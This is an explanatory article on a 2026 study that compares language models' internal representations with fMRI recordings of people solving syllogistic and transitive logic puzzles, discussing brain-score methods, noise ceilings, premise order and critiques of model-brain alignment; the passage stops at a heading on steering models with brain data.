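# Using human brain activity to improve the logical reasoning of language models: the Peking University and Tsinghua University study of 2026

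## What did the researchers report, and what is needed to understand it?

In a 2026 study, Mingqing Xiao, Kai Du and Zhouchen Lin, of Peking University, Tsinghua University and Microsoft Research Asia, used brain scans of people solving logic puzzles to correct and train language models. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text; ChatGPT runs on one. The researchers posted their paper, *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning* (2026), as a preprint on 10 June 2026. On 27 September, the Chinese news portal 网易 (NetEase) reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence｜不只是「像大脑」，人脑信号还能直接引导语言模型进行鲁棒推理* (2026) that the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* had published the study. All figures for the study come from the preprint.

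The researchers first compared ten openly available models with ten people on the same problems and found a partial similarity. They could use a model's internal states to predict activity in reasoning-related brain areas, reaching about 76% of the best score that such noisy scans allow, but only about 27% within a single type of problem. They then shifted the internal states of six models in directions computed from the scans. This corrected every wrong answer they worked on, although they kept checking the output against the correct answer and stopped once it matched. Training gave smaller gains. Adding the brain data to ordinary training on the correct answers raised accuracy on new problems by a further 2.2 percentage points on average. The largest gain was 13 points, which compares the best of five runs with the brain data to the best of five without.

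The puzzles call for deduction, which means judging whether a conclusion must be true if the premises are. Suppose that all blons are pink, all pink things are young, and Ken is a blon. Then Ken must be pink. If most blons were pink rather than all, Ken would probably be pink, but wouldn't have to be. Made-up words like "blon" keep solvers from relying on what they already know about the world. The conclusion doesn't depend on the premise about young things, so solvers also have to work out which premises to use.

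### Inside a language model

All ten models are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates them in two steps. In the first step, attention, the model computes an addition to the list at one position from the lists at that position and all earlier ones. In the second, a small network called the feed-forward network makes a further addition, working on each position separately. If xᵢ is the list at position i as it enters a layer, the two steps are:

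hᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ′ = hᵢ + FFN(hᵢ)

The next layer receives xᵢ′ and does the same again with its own settings.

The list a model holds at a given layer is its internal representation of the text up to that point, and the term Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ) is the attention output. Attention matters for logic because it is the only step that moves information between positions. The sentence about Ken being a blon and the sentence about blons being pink are in different positions, so a model can combine them only by moving information from one to the other. Xiao and colleagues took their measurements at the last token of the problem, just before the model answers True or False. Attention from that position can draw on all the premises and the conclusion.

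What the two steps compute depends on the model's parameters. The ten models in the study have between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters each. Training adjusts these on a vast amount of text until the model predicts the next token well. A representation, by contrast, exists only while the model is processing a particular text. Because it is a list of numbers, the researchers were able to compare it with measurements from brains, and to change it mid-run to see whether the answer changed.

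### What a brain scan records

The human brain measurements come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood supply rather than recording nerve cells directly. When a patch of brain becomes active, it uses more oxygen, and the body sends it more fresh blood than it needs. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, has different magnetic properties with and without oxygen, so the scanner can detect the surplus. *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity*, a short review of the field, calls the signal an indirect measure of neural activity. According to *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data*, the signal mainly reflects the input that groups of nerve cells receive, and to a lesser extent their output.

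The scanner divides the brain into voxels, small blocks a few millimetres across, and records one signal for each. In the data that Xiao and colleagues used, a voxel measures two millimetres on each side after processing. Each voxel contains a great many nerve cells, so its signal combines their activity.

The signal is also slow. *Making Sense of Real-Time Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging (rtfMRI) and rtfMRI Neurofeedback* reports that it peaks about five to six seconds after the activity that causes it and returns to baseline after 12 to 15 seconds. The change in signal is weak compared with the noise, usually around 0.5% to 1.5%, though it can reach 5% in the part of the brain that first processes vision.

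The slowness of the blood signal is a bigger problem for a study of reasoning than for a study of looking at pictures. Xiao and colleagues report that most response times in their data were around one to three seconds, so a person has typically pressed the button before the blood signal for that judgement peaks. The scan cannot show one inference leading to the next. It gives a pattern of voxel values for the problem as a whole, and the researchers say they work only with such aggregates. They suggest that much faster electrical or magnetic recordings from the scalp (EEG and MEG) might one day follow the intermediate steps.

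### Language and reasoning in the brain

A person who reads about Ken and the blons has to understand the sentences and then work out what follows from them. Neuroscientists have good evidence that different parts of the brain do these two things.

The language network is a set of areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that respond when someone understands or produces language, whether spoken, written or signed. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, describe how it responds most strongly to sentences, less to lists of unconnected words, and least to lists of nonsense words. Researchers use that difference to find the network in each person, since its exact position varies. The multiple-demand network lies in the frontal and parietal lobes of both hemispheres and becomes active during many kinds of difficult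 tasks, whatever their content, from remembering positions to doing arithmetic.

Researchers are less certain which brain regions are involved in deduction itself. Early imaging studies gave such inconsistent results that the researcher Vinod Goel doubted whether the brain had a single system for it. In 2011 Prado and colleagues pooled those studies in a meta-analysis and found more agreement. *Imaging deductive reasoning and the new paradigm* summarises their result as a core system, mainly on the left, that takes part in deduction generally, with further areas involved depending on the type of problem. The core includes parts of the frontal lobe, the posterior parietal cortex and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. In *Deductive‐reasoning brain networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) analysed 38 articles with a newer method and found a broadly similar set of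 regions, plus the insula, a fold of cortex beneath the frontal and temporal lobes. Xiao and colleagues took their "reasoning regions" from the 2011 analysis.

Anatomical names can be too coarse to distinguish reasoning areas from language areas. The left inferior frontal gyrus, for example, appears both among the reasoning regions and in the language network, but it is a large fold of cortex where areas with different functions can sit side by side. Showing that language and reasoning are separate therefore requires evidence from individual brains, or from people who have lost one ability and kept the other.

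Fedorenko and colleagues reviewed evidence of both kinds in a 2024 *Nature* article. Some people with severe aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, can still do mathematics, plan, reason about causes and solve formal logic problems. In healthy people, the language areas are largely inactive during such tasks if no language is involved. Conversely, some people with brain damage have trouble reasoning although their language appears intact. The researchers conclude that language serves mainly to communicate thoughts, and that thinking does not depend on it.

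Logic had received less attention in this work than arithmetic or social reasoning. Fedorenko's group at MIT studied it with colleagues in Britain and at Berkeley in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought…* (Kean, Fung and colleagues, 2026), published on 6 July. They scanned 29 healthy adults, 23 of whom judged short if-then arguments. An easy argument ran forwards: if the block is large, it is blue; the block is large; so it is blue. A hard one ran backwards: if the block is large, it is blue; the block is not blue; so it is not large. The two forms require about the same reading, but the hard form requires more deduction, so subtracting the brain's response to the easy form from its response to the hard form should remove the activity due to reading and leave the activity due to deduction.

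In the language network, the subtraction showed almost no difference between easy and hard arguments. The estimated difference was −0.04, compared with 1.55 between reading sentences and reading nonsense words. The language areas responded to both forms of argument about as strongly as to ordinary sentences of similar length, as expected of areas involved in reading the premises. The subtraction would miss any reasoning that the language areas did equally on easy and hard arguments. The similar response to ordinary sentences, which contain no logic to work through, makes such reasoning less likely.

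The multiple-demand network did not respond more to the harder deductions either. It did respond strongly to induction, in which participants had to discover the rule that turned one list of numbers into another. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *Separating logic and language*, the university's own account of the work, calls the deduction result surprising because many scientists had expected this network to matter for logic. The 2024 article had also listed logical reasoning among the network's tasks. A search of the whole brain found several other frontal and parietal areas that did respond more to the harder deductions. This gives some independent support for treating deduction as a separate system, as Xiao and colleagues do, although the two groups used different methods to locate their areas.

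Kean and colleagues also tested two men with severe aphasia, S.A., aged 78, and G.S., aged 50. Both had extensive damage to the language areas and marked trouble telling who did what to whom in a sentence such as "The diver splashed the dolphin". On the number-list task, S.A. still found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. 39 of 40, in line with healthy people of similar age. On a standard intelligence test that involves picking the missing piece of a visual pattern, S.A. scored 25 out of 30 and G.S. 26, which is 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages.

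These scores are striking, but neither man took the if-then test, because it consists of sentences. The pattern test involves both deduction and induction, so the evidence that deduction survives the loss of language comes from two people and a mixed task. Only the scans provide evidence that deduction by itself bypasses the language areas. Kean and colleagues acknowledge the small number of patients, which they attribute to the rarity of such profound aphasia, and call for purely deductive tests without words. Their findings also cover only adults, so it remains an open question whether children need language to learn to reason.

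Not everyone accepts the wider thesis. Other researchers have found that people with aphasia whose language is worse also tend to do worse on some reasoning tasks. Kean and colleagues answer that a stroke often damages neighbouring areas together, so a person who loses one ability and keeps the other is more informative than a correlation. That seems right as a matter of method. Watumull, in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, objects from linguistic theory and aesthetics, and holds that language creates thoughts and is primarily for communicating with oneself. The philosopher Guy Dove told The New York Times (2024) that the *Nature* article went too far. The comparison with language models needs only the narrower finding that, in adult brains, the areas that process sentences are largely distinct from those that respond to the demands of deduction.

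A language model has no such division built into it, and because it learns from text alone, it might acquire something like the language network and little else. In the same newspaper article, the linguist Kyle Mahowald said he suspected that systems like ChatGPT were starting to mimic the language network but falling short on reasoning. Yet text also records a great deal of human reasoning, and a model that has to predict the last line of an argument will do better if it can compute what follows from the earlier lines. Some of the ten models in the study were more accurate than the average participant on the problems used in the scanner. That doesn't show that they reason as people do, because a model might reach right answers by relying on patterns of wording instead.

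Earlier studies had compared the internal activity of language models with the language network and found clear correspondences, but they left the reasoning regions largely unexamined. Those regions are a harder test of whether models resemble the brain. A model trained on text could resemble the language network simply because both process language, but that would not explain a resemblance to regions that take over once a person has read the sentences.

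## What brain recordings, logic problems and models were used?

Xiao and colleagues used existing brain recordings from ds003076, a dataset on OpenNeuro, a website for sharing brain scans. The neuroscientists Marisa Lytle, Jérôme Prado and James Booth posted it there in 2020. The dataset covers 17 adults aged 19 to 30, who solved two types of logic problem in the scanner over four sessions.

The analysis included only ten of the 17 people. Xiao and colleagues excluded six who had missing answers or scored below chance in one of the sessions, and a seventh because their software could not process that person's anatomical scan well enough to align it with a standard brain. The remaining ten answered 86.4% of the problems correctly on average, and none had a perfect score. Excluding people who score below chance raises the average, so 86.4% describes people who could do the task rather than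 adults in general.

Prado, Mutreja and Booth (2012) had already used these scans in *Fractionating the neural substrates of transitive reasoning* to ask whether people solve such problems with spatial or verbal representations. For arguments about classes, activity in parts of the left inferior frontal gyrus and left posterior parietal cortex rose with the number of relations. A separate task had identified these parts as verbal. Activity there did not rise in this way for arguments about order along a line. Both areas are among the "reasoning regions" that Xiao and colleagues use, so those regions probably do some verbal processing too, at least for arguments about classes.

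### One problem in the scanner

In each trial, three premises appeared one below the other at two-second intervals, and the conclusion appeared at six seconds. The participant then had up to six seconds to press one of two buttons to indicate whether the conclusion followed from the premises. The next trial started about three seconds after the button press. *A neuroimaging dataset of deductive reasoning in school-aged children* (Lytle, Prado and Booth, 2020) describes a children's version of the same tasks, in which participants also heard each problem through headphones.

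Syllogistic problems are about which classes things belong to. The problem about Ken and the blons can be solved with only two of its three premises. If the conclusion had been that Ken is young, all three would have been needed. Half of the problems require two premises and half require three.

Transitive problems concern order along a scale. In one, Ned is slower than Max, Max is slower than Sam, and Sam is slower than Rob. The participant has to judge whether Sam is slower than Ned. The first two statements are enough to show that Sam is faster than Ned, so the answer is False.

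The invented words keep solvers from relying on what they already know. The adjectives are ordinary words, but everyday experience doesn't support premises such as the one about pink things being young, so solvers have to take them as given. Invented words also make it less likely that a problem appeared in a language model's training text, but they can't rule it out, because the scanner problems have been online since 2020. The test problems that Xiao and colleagues later generated with new words are a better safeguard against this.

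### Why always answering "True" scores 67%

The dataset has 36 problems of each type, in these proportions:

| Conclusion | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative ("Ken is pink") | 18 | 6 |
| Negative ("Ken is not pink") | 6 | 6 |

Lytle and colleagues say the negative conclusions were meant to make the answers less predictable. This worked only partly, since 24 of every 36 answers are still "True".

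Xiao and colleagues dropped two transitive problems because their premises went in a circle, which left 36 syllogistic and 34 transitive problems. The description of the children's dataset includes a problem of this kind as an example of a valid argument. Its premises are that Wes is older than Pam, Pam is older than Tim, and Tim is older than Wes. The stated conclusion, that Wes is older than Tim, follows from the first two premises but contradicts the third.

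The ten models scored between 71.4% and 97.1% on the 70 problems. The weakest, Llama2-7B-Chat, made 20 errors, and the strongest, Llama3.3-70B-Instruct, made two. Answering "True" every time would score about 67%. Llama2-7B-Chat got only two to four more problems right than that, depending on the correct answers to the dropped problems, so its score is hardly evidence of reasoning. The researchers use brain data to correct wrong answers, and Llama3.3-70B-Instruct's two errors leave them very little to correct.

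The same baseline applies to the human participants. If "below chance" means below 50%, a participant who pressed "True" throughout would have passed the accuracy check. Their average accuracy of 86.4% suggests that few of the ten answered in anything like this way.

### From a scan to one response per problem

To compare brains with models, the researchers needed a single number for each voxel and each problem. A new problem started roughly every 10 to 12 seconds, before the blood signal from the last one had settled, so the responses to neighbouring problems overlapped and the researchers could not read the number directly from the recording.

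The usual remedy is to treat the recording as a sum of overlapping responses and work out the size of each. If y(t) is a voxel's signal at time t, the model is:

y(t) = β₁h(t − t₁) + β₂h(t − t₂) + … + noise

Here tₖ is the time of problem k, h is the shape of the rise and fall in the blood signal, and βₖ is the size of the response to problem k. The researchers wanted the β values, which they estimated with GLMSingle, a program that improves on the basic method. It selects the shape h separately for each voxel, because blood flow responds faster in some places than in others. It also estimates and removes sources of noise, and it uses ridge regression, a fit that penalises large values, to keep overlapping responses from producing extreme estimates.

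GLMSingle tunes its settings by checking how well responses repeat, but each participant saw each problem only once. Xiao and colleagues therefore treated problems as repeats of one another if they belonged to the same condition and the participant answered them all correctly or all incorrectly. This is enough for tuning, but each β still comes from a single trial, so its noise can't be reduced by averaging repeated measurements of the same problem.

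To choose voxels in the reasoning regions, the researchers first drew small spheres around the locations reported in the 2011 meta-analysis. Then, for each participant, they compared each voxel's activity during correct judgements, from the appearance of the conclusion to the button press, with its activity during the six seconds of reading premises. They did this for each problem type, took the higher of the two results, and kept the 10% of voxels that responded most strongly to judging. The β values of those voxels for one problem make up the brain's response to it.

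This comparison is an imperfect measure of deduction. People can start combining premises before they see the conclusion, so subtracting the reading period removes some of the reasoning. Some of the chosen voxels may also reflect preparation to move a finger, because only the judging period ends with a button press and the mask includes the precentral gyrus, which helps control movement.

The researchers applied the same selection rule to the language network and the multiple-demand network, starting from a standard outline of each. The "language" voxels are therefore those inside the outline that responded most to judging a conclusion. They were not chosen for responding more to sentences than to nonsense words, so they may not be the voxels most specialised for language. When the researchers compared the reasoning regions with the language network, they were comparing two sets of voxels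 that were both active during judgement.

### The ten models

All ten models are open, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. The researchers needed open models because they had to read and change the models' internal representations.

| Developer | Models |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B |
| Meta | Llama2-7B-Chat, Llama3-8B-Instruct, Llama3.3-70B-Instruct |
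| Mistral AI | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
| Microsoft | Phi-4-mini-Instruct |
| Google | Gemma2-9B-it |

The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. The models date from 2023 to 2025, and most are small. Xiao and colleagues wanted models that still make measurable errors on such basic problems.

The researchers instructed each model to assume that the premises were true and to reply "True" if the conclusion followed logically and "False" otherwise. The premises and conclusion came next, as a numbered text. The researchers counted only the first word of the reply and had the model always produce its most probable word. Writing out intermediate steps usually helps with logic, but the models had no chance to do so. This roughly matches the participants' situation, since they mostly answered within three seconds. An eleventh model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, does write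 out its reasoning, and the researchers used it in a separate steering experiment.

### New problems in every possible order

Seventy problems are too few to both train and test a model, so the researchers generated new ones with different invented words, names and adjectives. They then presented each problem with its premises in every possible order:

| Premises | Different problems | Orders of each | Test items |
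|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,600 | 6 | 9,600 |
| 4 | 400 | 24 | 9,600 |
| 5 | 160 | 120 | 19,200 |
| 6 | 80 | 720 | 57,600 |

Half of the answers are "True" and half "False", so a model that always answers "True" scores 50%. In problems with four or more premises, every premise is needed. The 57,600 items with six premises are 80 problems, each asked in 720 different orders. A model's answers to the same problem in different orders are unlikely to be independent, so the item counts make the test look larger than it is. The study used another 160 three-premise problems, in six orders each, to choose the best version of a model during training.

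The order of premises makes no difference in logic, but it matters for a language model because attention at each position can draw only on earlier positions. If the premises appear in the order a proof uses them, the model can connect each one to the last as it processes them. In a jumbled list, a premise may appear before the one that precedes it in the proof, so the model has to connect the two at a later position, with fewer layers left for the rest of the chain.

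In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) measured the effect with if-then rules, also full of invented words. A model had to write a complete proof, and any invalid step counted as failure. With 12 rules, GPT-4-turbo succeeded on 96.5% of problems when the rules were in proof order and on 76% to 84.5% in other orders. Reversing the order lowered the success rate of Google's PaLM 2-L from 88% to 57.5%. The models tended to use the next rule on the list even when its conditions had not yet been established, and made up the missing facts. Chen and colleagues suggest that the cause is either the models' left-to-right design or habits learned from the training text.

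The 2025 paper *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* notes that the order of premises also affects the conclusions people draw. In the paper's own experiment, reversing the premises made most of the models commit fewer fallacies.

The effect is smaller in some later tests. In *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does*, He, He and colleagues (2025) tested models close to those in the brain study on three sets of logic problems. Shuffling the premises lowered the accuracy of two Llama models by about two percentage points on average and made almost no difference to Mistral-7B. Adding shuffled copies of the problems to ordinary training on the answers raised accuracy on shuffled problems by about 7 to 14 points on average, depending on the model. Training can therefore reduce sensitivity to order without any brain data.

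Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that reshuffling the premises changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points on problems about who stands in front of whom. But the premises were already in random order, so they did not test the proof order, which suited the earlier models best. Rewording the premises throughout, from "Amy is in front of Bob" to "Bob is behind Amy", lowered accuracy by a further 9 points for GPT-4.1 and 11 for GPT-5. Xiao and colleagues describe reordering their test premises but not rewording them in this way, so a model could do well on their tests and still make more errors when premises are reworded.

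Premise order matters especially here because the scanner problems follow a fixed pattern. In the syllogistic ones, for example, the character always comes in the third premise. A model trained on them could learn to rely on the position of a premise instead of working out what follows logically, and testing every order would reveal this. The answer should stay the same when the order changes, but the model's representation need not. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, studied 16 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on chains of number rules. The more accurate models represented different orders more distinctly, although the link was weaker for longer chains and does not show that one causes the other.

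## How alike are the models and the brain during reasoning?

The researchers compared the models with the brain using a measure called neural predictivity, or brain score. They gave a model the same problem that a person had solved in the scanner, then tested how well a simple formula could predict the person's brain response from the numbers inside the model. If the predictions are good, the model and the brain share some information about the problems, though they may use it differently.

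### How the score is calculated

A model produces far more numbers than the formula can use, so Xiao and colleagues first chose the ones that respond to reasoning. They ran each model under two conditions. In the first, it judged the conclusion as usual. In the second, it received only the premises and was told to read them, do nothing, and reply "I have read the premises". From the attention outputs and layer outputs at the last token, the researchers kept the numbers that responded most to judging compared with reading. They kept as many as one layer holds, often several thousand. Only the first condition calls for a True or False answer, so some of the chosen numbers may relate more to giving the answer than to working it out.

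The next step is ridge regression. If x is the list of chosen numbers for one problem and y is the list of voxel responses, the formula predicts

ŷ = Wx + b

where W is a table of weights, with one row for each voxel, and b is a constant for each voxel. The researchers fitted W and b on 80% of the problems by making this sum as small as possible:

Σ‖y − Wx − b‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, and the software chose its strength, λ, automatically. The penalty matters because the formula is fitted to only 56 problems (80% of the total), while each voxel has a weight for every chosen number. Without the penalty, the formula could reproduce all 56 responses exactly, including the noise, and then fail on new problems.

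The researchers applied the formula to the remaining 14 problems and calculated, for each voxel, the Pearson correlation between the predicted and measured responses. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the measurements, and 0 means no linear relation. They did this five times, testing each problem once, and averaged the five correlations. To get the raw score, they took the median across each person's voxels, then the median of those values across the ten people.

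### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model of the brain would not reach a correlation of 1, because each response comes from a single noisy trial. The researchers therefore divided the raw score by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest score possible with these data.

To estimate it, they predicted one participant's responses from those of other participants, again with ridge regression. They did this for groups of every size from two to ten. Predictions tend to improve as the group grows, so they fitted a curve to estimate the result for an unlimited number of people:

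v = v₀(1 − e^(−s/τ₀))

Here s is the size of the group, v is the correlation, and τ₀ sets how quickly the curve levels off. The level it approaches, v₀, is the ceiling for one voxel in one person. Averaging v₀ over all voxels and people gave these values:

| Regions | All problems | Syllogistic | Transitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.257 | 0.299 | 0.28 |
| Multiple-demand | 0.248 | 0.287 | 0.26 |
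| Language | 0.253 | 0.293 | 0.27 |

These correlations are low but not unusual. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues found ceilings of 0.32 and 0.20 in two fMRI datasets of people reading or listening to language. Extrapolating from ten people is uncertain, however, and an error in the ceiling changes the final percentage. If the true ceiling for all problems were 0.30, a score of 76% would become 65%.

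### Why the score falls from 76% to 27%

Across all 70 problems, the models' average score in the reasoning regions was about 76% of the ceiling. When the researchers analysed syllogistic and transitive problems separately, the average was about 27% for each type. Multiplying these percentages by the ceilings gives raw correlations of roughly 0.20 for all problems and 0.08 within a type.

The preprint describes these percentages as shares of the "explainable variance", but they are ratios of correlations. The share of variance that a linear prediction explains corresponds to the square of the correlation, so the figures would be about 58% and 7%, and "76% of explainable variance" makes the match sound closer than it is. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, use R² instead, partly because it gives the fraction of variance directly.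 Schrimpf and colleagues also divided by a ceiling, as the logic study does.

The drop from 76% to 27% can be explained largely by the difference between the two problem types. If a voxel responded more strongly to every transitive problem than to any syllogistic one, a formula that could only tell the types apart would do well on a mixed test set, because it would predict a high value for one type and a low value for the other. Within a single type, it would predict the same value every time and miss any differences between problems. Xiao and colleagues found that both the models' representations and the brain responses partly separate the two types, and they write that this "largely accounts for" the higher score.

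The 76% therefore mostly reflects a distinction that a model could make from wording alone. "All blons are pink" and "Ned is slower than Max" differ in grammar and vocabulary as well as in the deduction they require. Some of the separation in the brain data could also come from the processing, because the researchers estimated the responses to the two types in separate runs of GLMSingle, with a different average response time for each.

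As a check, the researchers also tested untrained versions of the models, which had random parameters but kept the trained tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. These versions had learned nothing about language or logic, yet they still scored above zero on the mixed problems. Different words produce different numbers even in a random network, and Xiao and colleagues think this was enough to separate the problem types. Within a single type, the untrained models scored close to zero. The trained models scored higher in every comparison (p < 0.001, meaning that if there were no real difference, one this large would arise less than once in a thousand times).

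The 27% is therefore the more informative result, although it is smaller. It cannot come from telling the two types apart, and it reflects something the models acquired in training. They seem to have acquired this mainly by learning to predict text, since the base versions of Llama2-7B and Qwen2-7B, which were not later trained to follow instructions, had similar scores.

Another reason to doubt the 76% is that the ceiling of 0.257 may be too low, which would make the percentage too high. If people's brains separate the two types of problem in a similar way, mixing the types should make one person's responses easier to predict from another's, just as it makes them easier to predict from a model. The ceiling for all problems should then be higher than the ceilings for the separate types, but it is lower in all three sets of regions.

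The within-type result has a different weakness, which is its small amount of data. Each type has 34 or 36 problems, so each test set contains about seven. With seven data points, the correlation between two unrelated quantities is typically about 0.4 above or below zero, five times the raw score of 0.08. Averaging over five test sets and taking medians over many voxels and ten people removes much of this noise, and the near-zero scores of the untrained models suggest that the method does not create a false similarity. Even so, small differences between models or brain regions are hard to trust.

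### Which brain regions match best?

Xiao and colleagues report these significant differences between regions:

| Problems | Higher score | Lower score | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Reasoning | Language | < 0.001 |
| All | Multiple-demand | Language | < 0.001 |
| Syllogistic | Reasoning | Multiple-demand | 0.001 |
| Syllogistic | Reasoning | Language | 0.009 |
| Transitive | Reasoning | Multiple-demand | 0.01 |

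The preprint concludes that the models correspond more closely to the reasoning regions than to the multiple-demand or language regions, but only the results for syllogistic problems fully support this. It reports no significant difference between the reasoning and multiple-demand regions across all problems, or between the reasoning and language regions for transitive problems.

The order of the regions also changes: the multiple-demand network scores above the language network when the two types of problem are mixed, but level with it or below it when they are separate. The researchers suggest that the multiple-demand network reflects general demands that vary across problems, while the reasoning regions reflect more of the structure specific to each type. This is plausible because the two types also differ in how long people take to answer them. Activity in a network that responds to effort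 would reflect that difference in the mixed analysis, but much less of it in the separate ones.

The researchers ran the tests across the ten models, so a low p-value suggests that an eleventh model would show the same pattern in these ten brains. It is only weak evidence that other people's brains would show it. If noise in these scans happened to favour the reasoning regions, it could do so for all ten models at once, and the test would treat this as ten separate observations. A test across participants would be more informative, although ten people would give it limited power. The comparison with language areas is also weaker than it sounds, because the researchers chose the "language" voxels for their activity during judgement.

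The models' middle layers generally predicted brain activity best, and attention outputs predicted it slightly better than layer outputs. This is one reason the researchers later chose to intervene on the attention outputs of the middle layers.

### What else can produce a high brain score?

Most criticism of brain scores concerns research on language comprehension, and much of it began with the 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues. They compared 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. The best model, GPT2-XL, reached 100% of the ceiling on one set. Schrimpf and colleagues took the results as evidence that the brain, like the model, works by predicting upcoming words.

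Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the same recordings, mainly a dataset in which people read short passages sentence by sentence. The 2021 study had split the sentences randomly into training and test sets, so sentences from the same passage could end up in both. Brain measurements taken close together tend to be similar, whatever the person is reading. To see how much this mattered, the researchers built a model that contained no language, only information about which sentences were close together in the same passage. It predicted the brain recordings better than GPT2-XL, and it accounted for 81.5% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 62.7% in the other.

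In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, published in *Nature Communications*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) extended this work to more models and all three datasets. Keeping whole passages, sentences or stories out of the training set solves the first problem, but they found that much of the remaining score had simple causes. In two of the datasets, the position of the text and the number of words accounted for more than 80% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained. In the third, these two features did so when combined with GloVe, which assigns each word the same numbers in every context. For an untrained GPT2-XL, position and number of words accounted for essentially all of the explained variance.

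The problem of neighbouring measurements is probably less serious in the logic study. Each puzzle is a separate item, and the models process each one on its own, so their representations contain no direct trace of which puzzles came close together in the scanner. Xiao and colleagues describe a five-fold split but don't say whether they kept neighbouring trials in the same fold.

Simple features are a greater worry. The untrained models rule out some of them, since a feature that even a random network passes on would have raised their within-type scores too. But a trained model may represent other simple features, such as whether the conclusion contains "not" or whether the answer is True, much more clearly than a random one. People's brains may well respond to the same features, since judging a negative statement may take more effort, and True and False require different buttons. A formula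 that used only these features would show how much of the 27% they can explain. Hadidi and colleagues made a similar comparison with position and word count, but the logic study reports none.

### How far does the criticism reach?

Nastase (2025), in *Open reviews*, assessed an earlier version of the *Nature Communications* paper. He called it "unequivocally correct" about certain errors of method, but worried that readers would dismiss the whole field because of them. Most of the other studies he checked had kept neighbouring data together. The three datasets were also unusual, with small samples and, in two cases, simplified texts. In a larger study, with about 100 people in each type of recording, models that were better at predicting words did predict brain activity better.

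In their published paper, Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusions to the three datasets they analysed. Among 28 studies of other datasets, they found only one that had mixed neighbouring data in this way. They add that noise and small samples may put large models at a disadvantage against simple ones. These points are a better defence of the field than of the logic study, which used ten people and 70 short, artificial puzzles and so resembles the criticised datasets more than the large ones that Nastase prefers.

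*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) applies a much stricter test. To pass, a model must predict brain activity better than a series of controls, including random numbers and the model's own numbers shifted in time. It must also reproduce how brain areas relate to one another, lose the expected predictions when a particular kind of information is removed, and come reasonably close to the level of agreement between brain recordings. None of the 146 final comparisons passed. The test can detect a likeness when there is one, at least in some data. When one brain recording replaced the model, the part of the test on relations between areas gave a positive result in one dataset but not in another.

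Still, the finding that none of the 146 comparisons passed is weaker evidence against brain-model likeness than it seems. Jia tested only small models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, and 134 of the 146 comparisons came from a single dataset. In the prediction stage, only 35 of 414 comparisons had a positive raw score, so most showed no apparent likeness for the controls to explain away. Jia also acknowledges that such strict controls can remove some genuine language-related signal. Jia makes a good case for stricter controls, but the results don't show whether larger models would pass them.

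### The more favourable evidence

López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, they review 25 fMRI studies published since 2023 and conclude that larger and more capable models tend to predict brain activity better, and that middle layers usually do best, as in the logic study. They see this as support for the "Platonic representation hypothesis", the idea that models converge on a common representation of the world as they improve. If brains represent the same world, improving models should become more like brains.

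The 25 studies do not all agree. In one, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed once the researchers allowed for their longer lists of numbers. In another, models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a developing child, came close to the highest scores, and getting better at predicting words did not raise their scores further. López-Cardona and colleagues judged qualitatively whether each study supported their hypotheses, and caution that the studies differ in data and methods. Nearly all the studies used stories, passages, pictures or films, so the review offers little direct evidence about deduction.

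Two newer papers address whether the correlations are an artefact. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that the correlations persist after shortening the models' lists of numbers and with other measures of similarity, and that they appear only in models trained on human language. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes models trained to predict brain activity badly while remaining good at modelling the same text. These models became worse at language tasks, especially those involving meaning and grammar. This suggests that whatever makes a model resemble the brain also helps it with language, although the training might have damaged useful information in other ways.

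Researchers also lack an agreed standard for a successful match. In vision, they can compare a model's layers with a known sequence of processing stages in the brain. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) points out that the stages of language processing are not understood well enough for such a comparison, so a good score could reflect a shared mechanism or a superficial correlation. The problem is at least as great for deduction, because researchers still disagree about which brain regions it involves.

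A larger experiment supports the idea that models resemble more of the brain than the language network. In *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used scans of 17 people who saw 180 concepts as sentences, groups of related words and labelled pictures. The models predicted brain activity better in areas that responded consistently to the same concept in all three forms, even where those areas responded only weakly to language. The method was almost the same as in the logic study, with ridge regression and five test sets, but each person saw between 720 and 1,080 items in each form. Each test set had at least 144 items, compared with about seven for a single type of logic problem.

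## How does a brain scan become a change inside a model?

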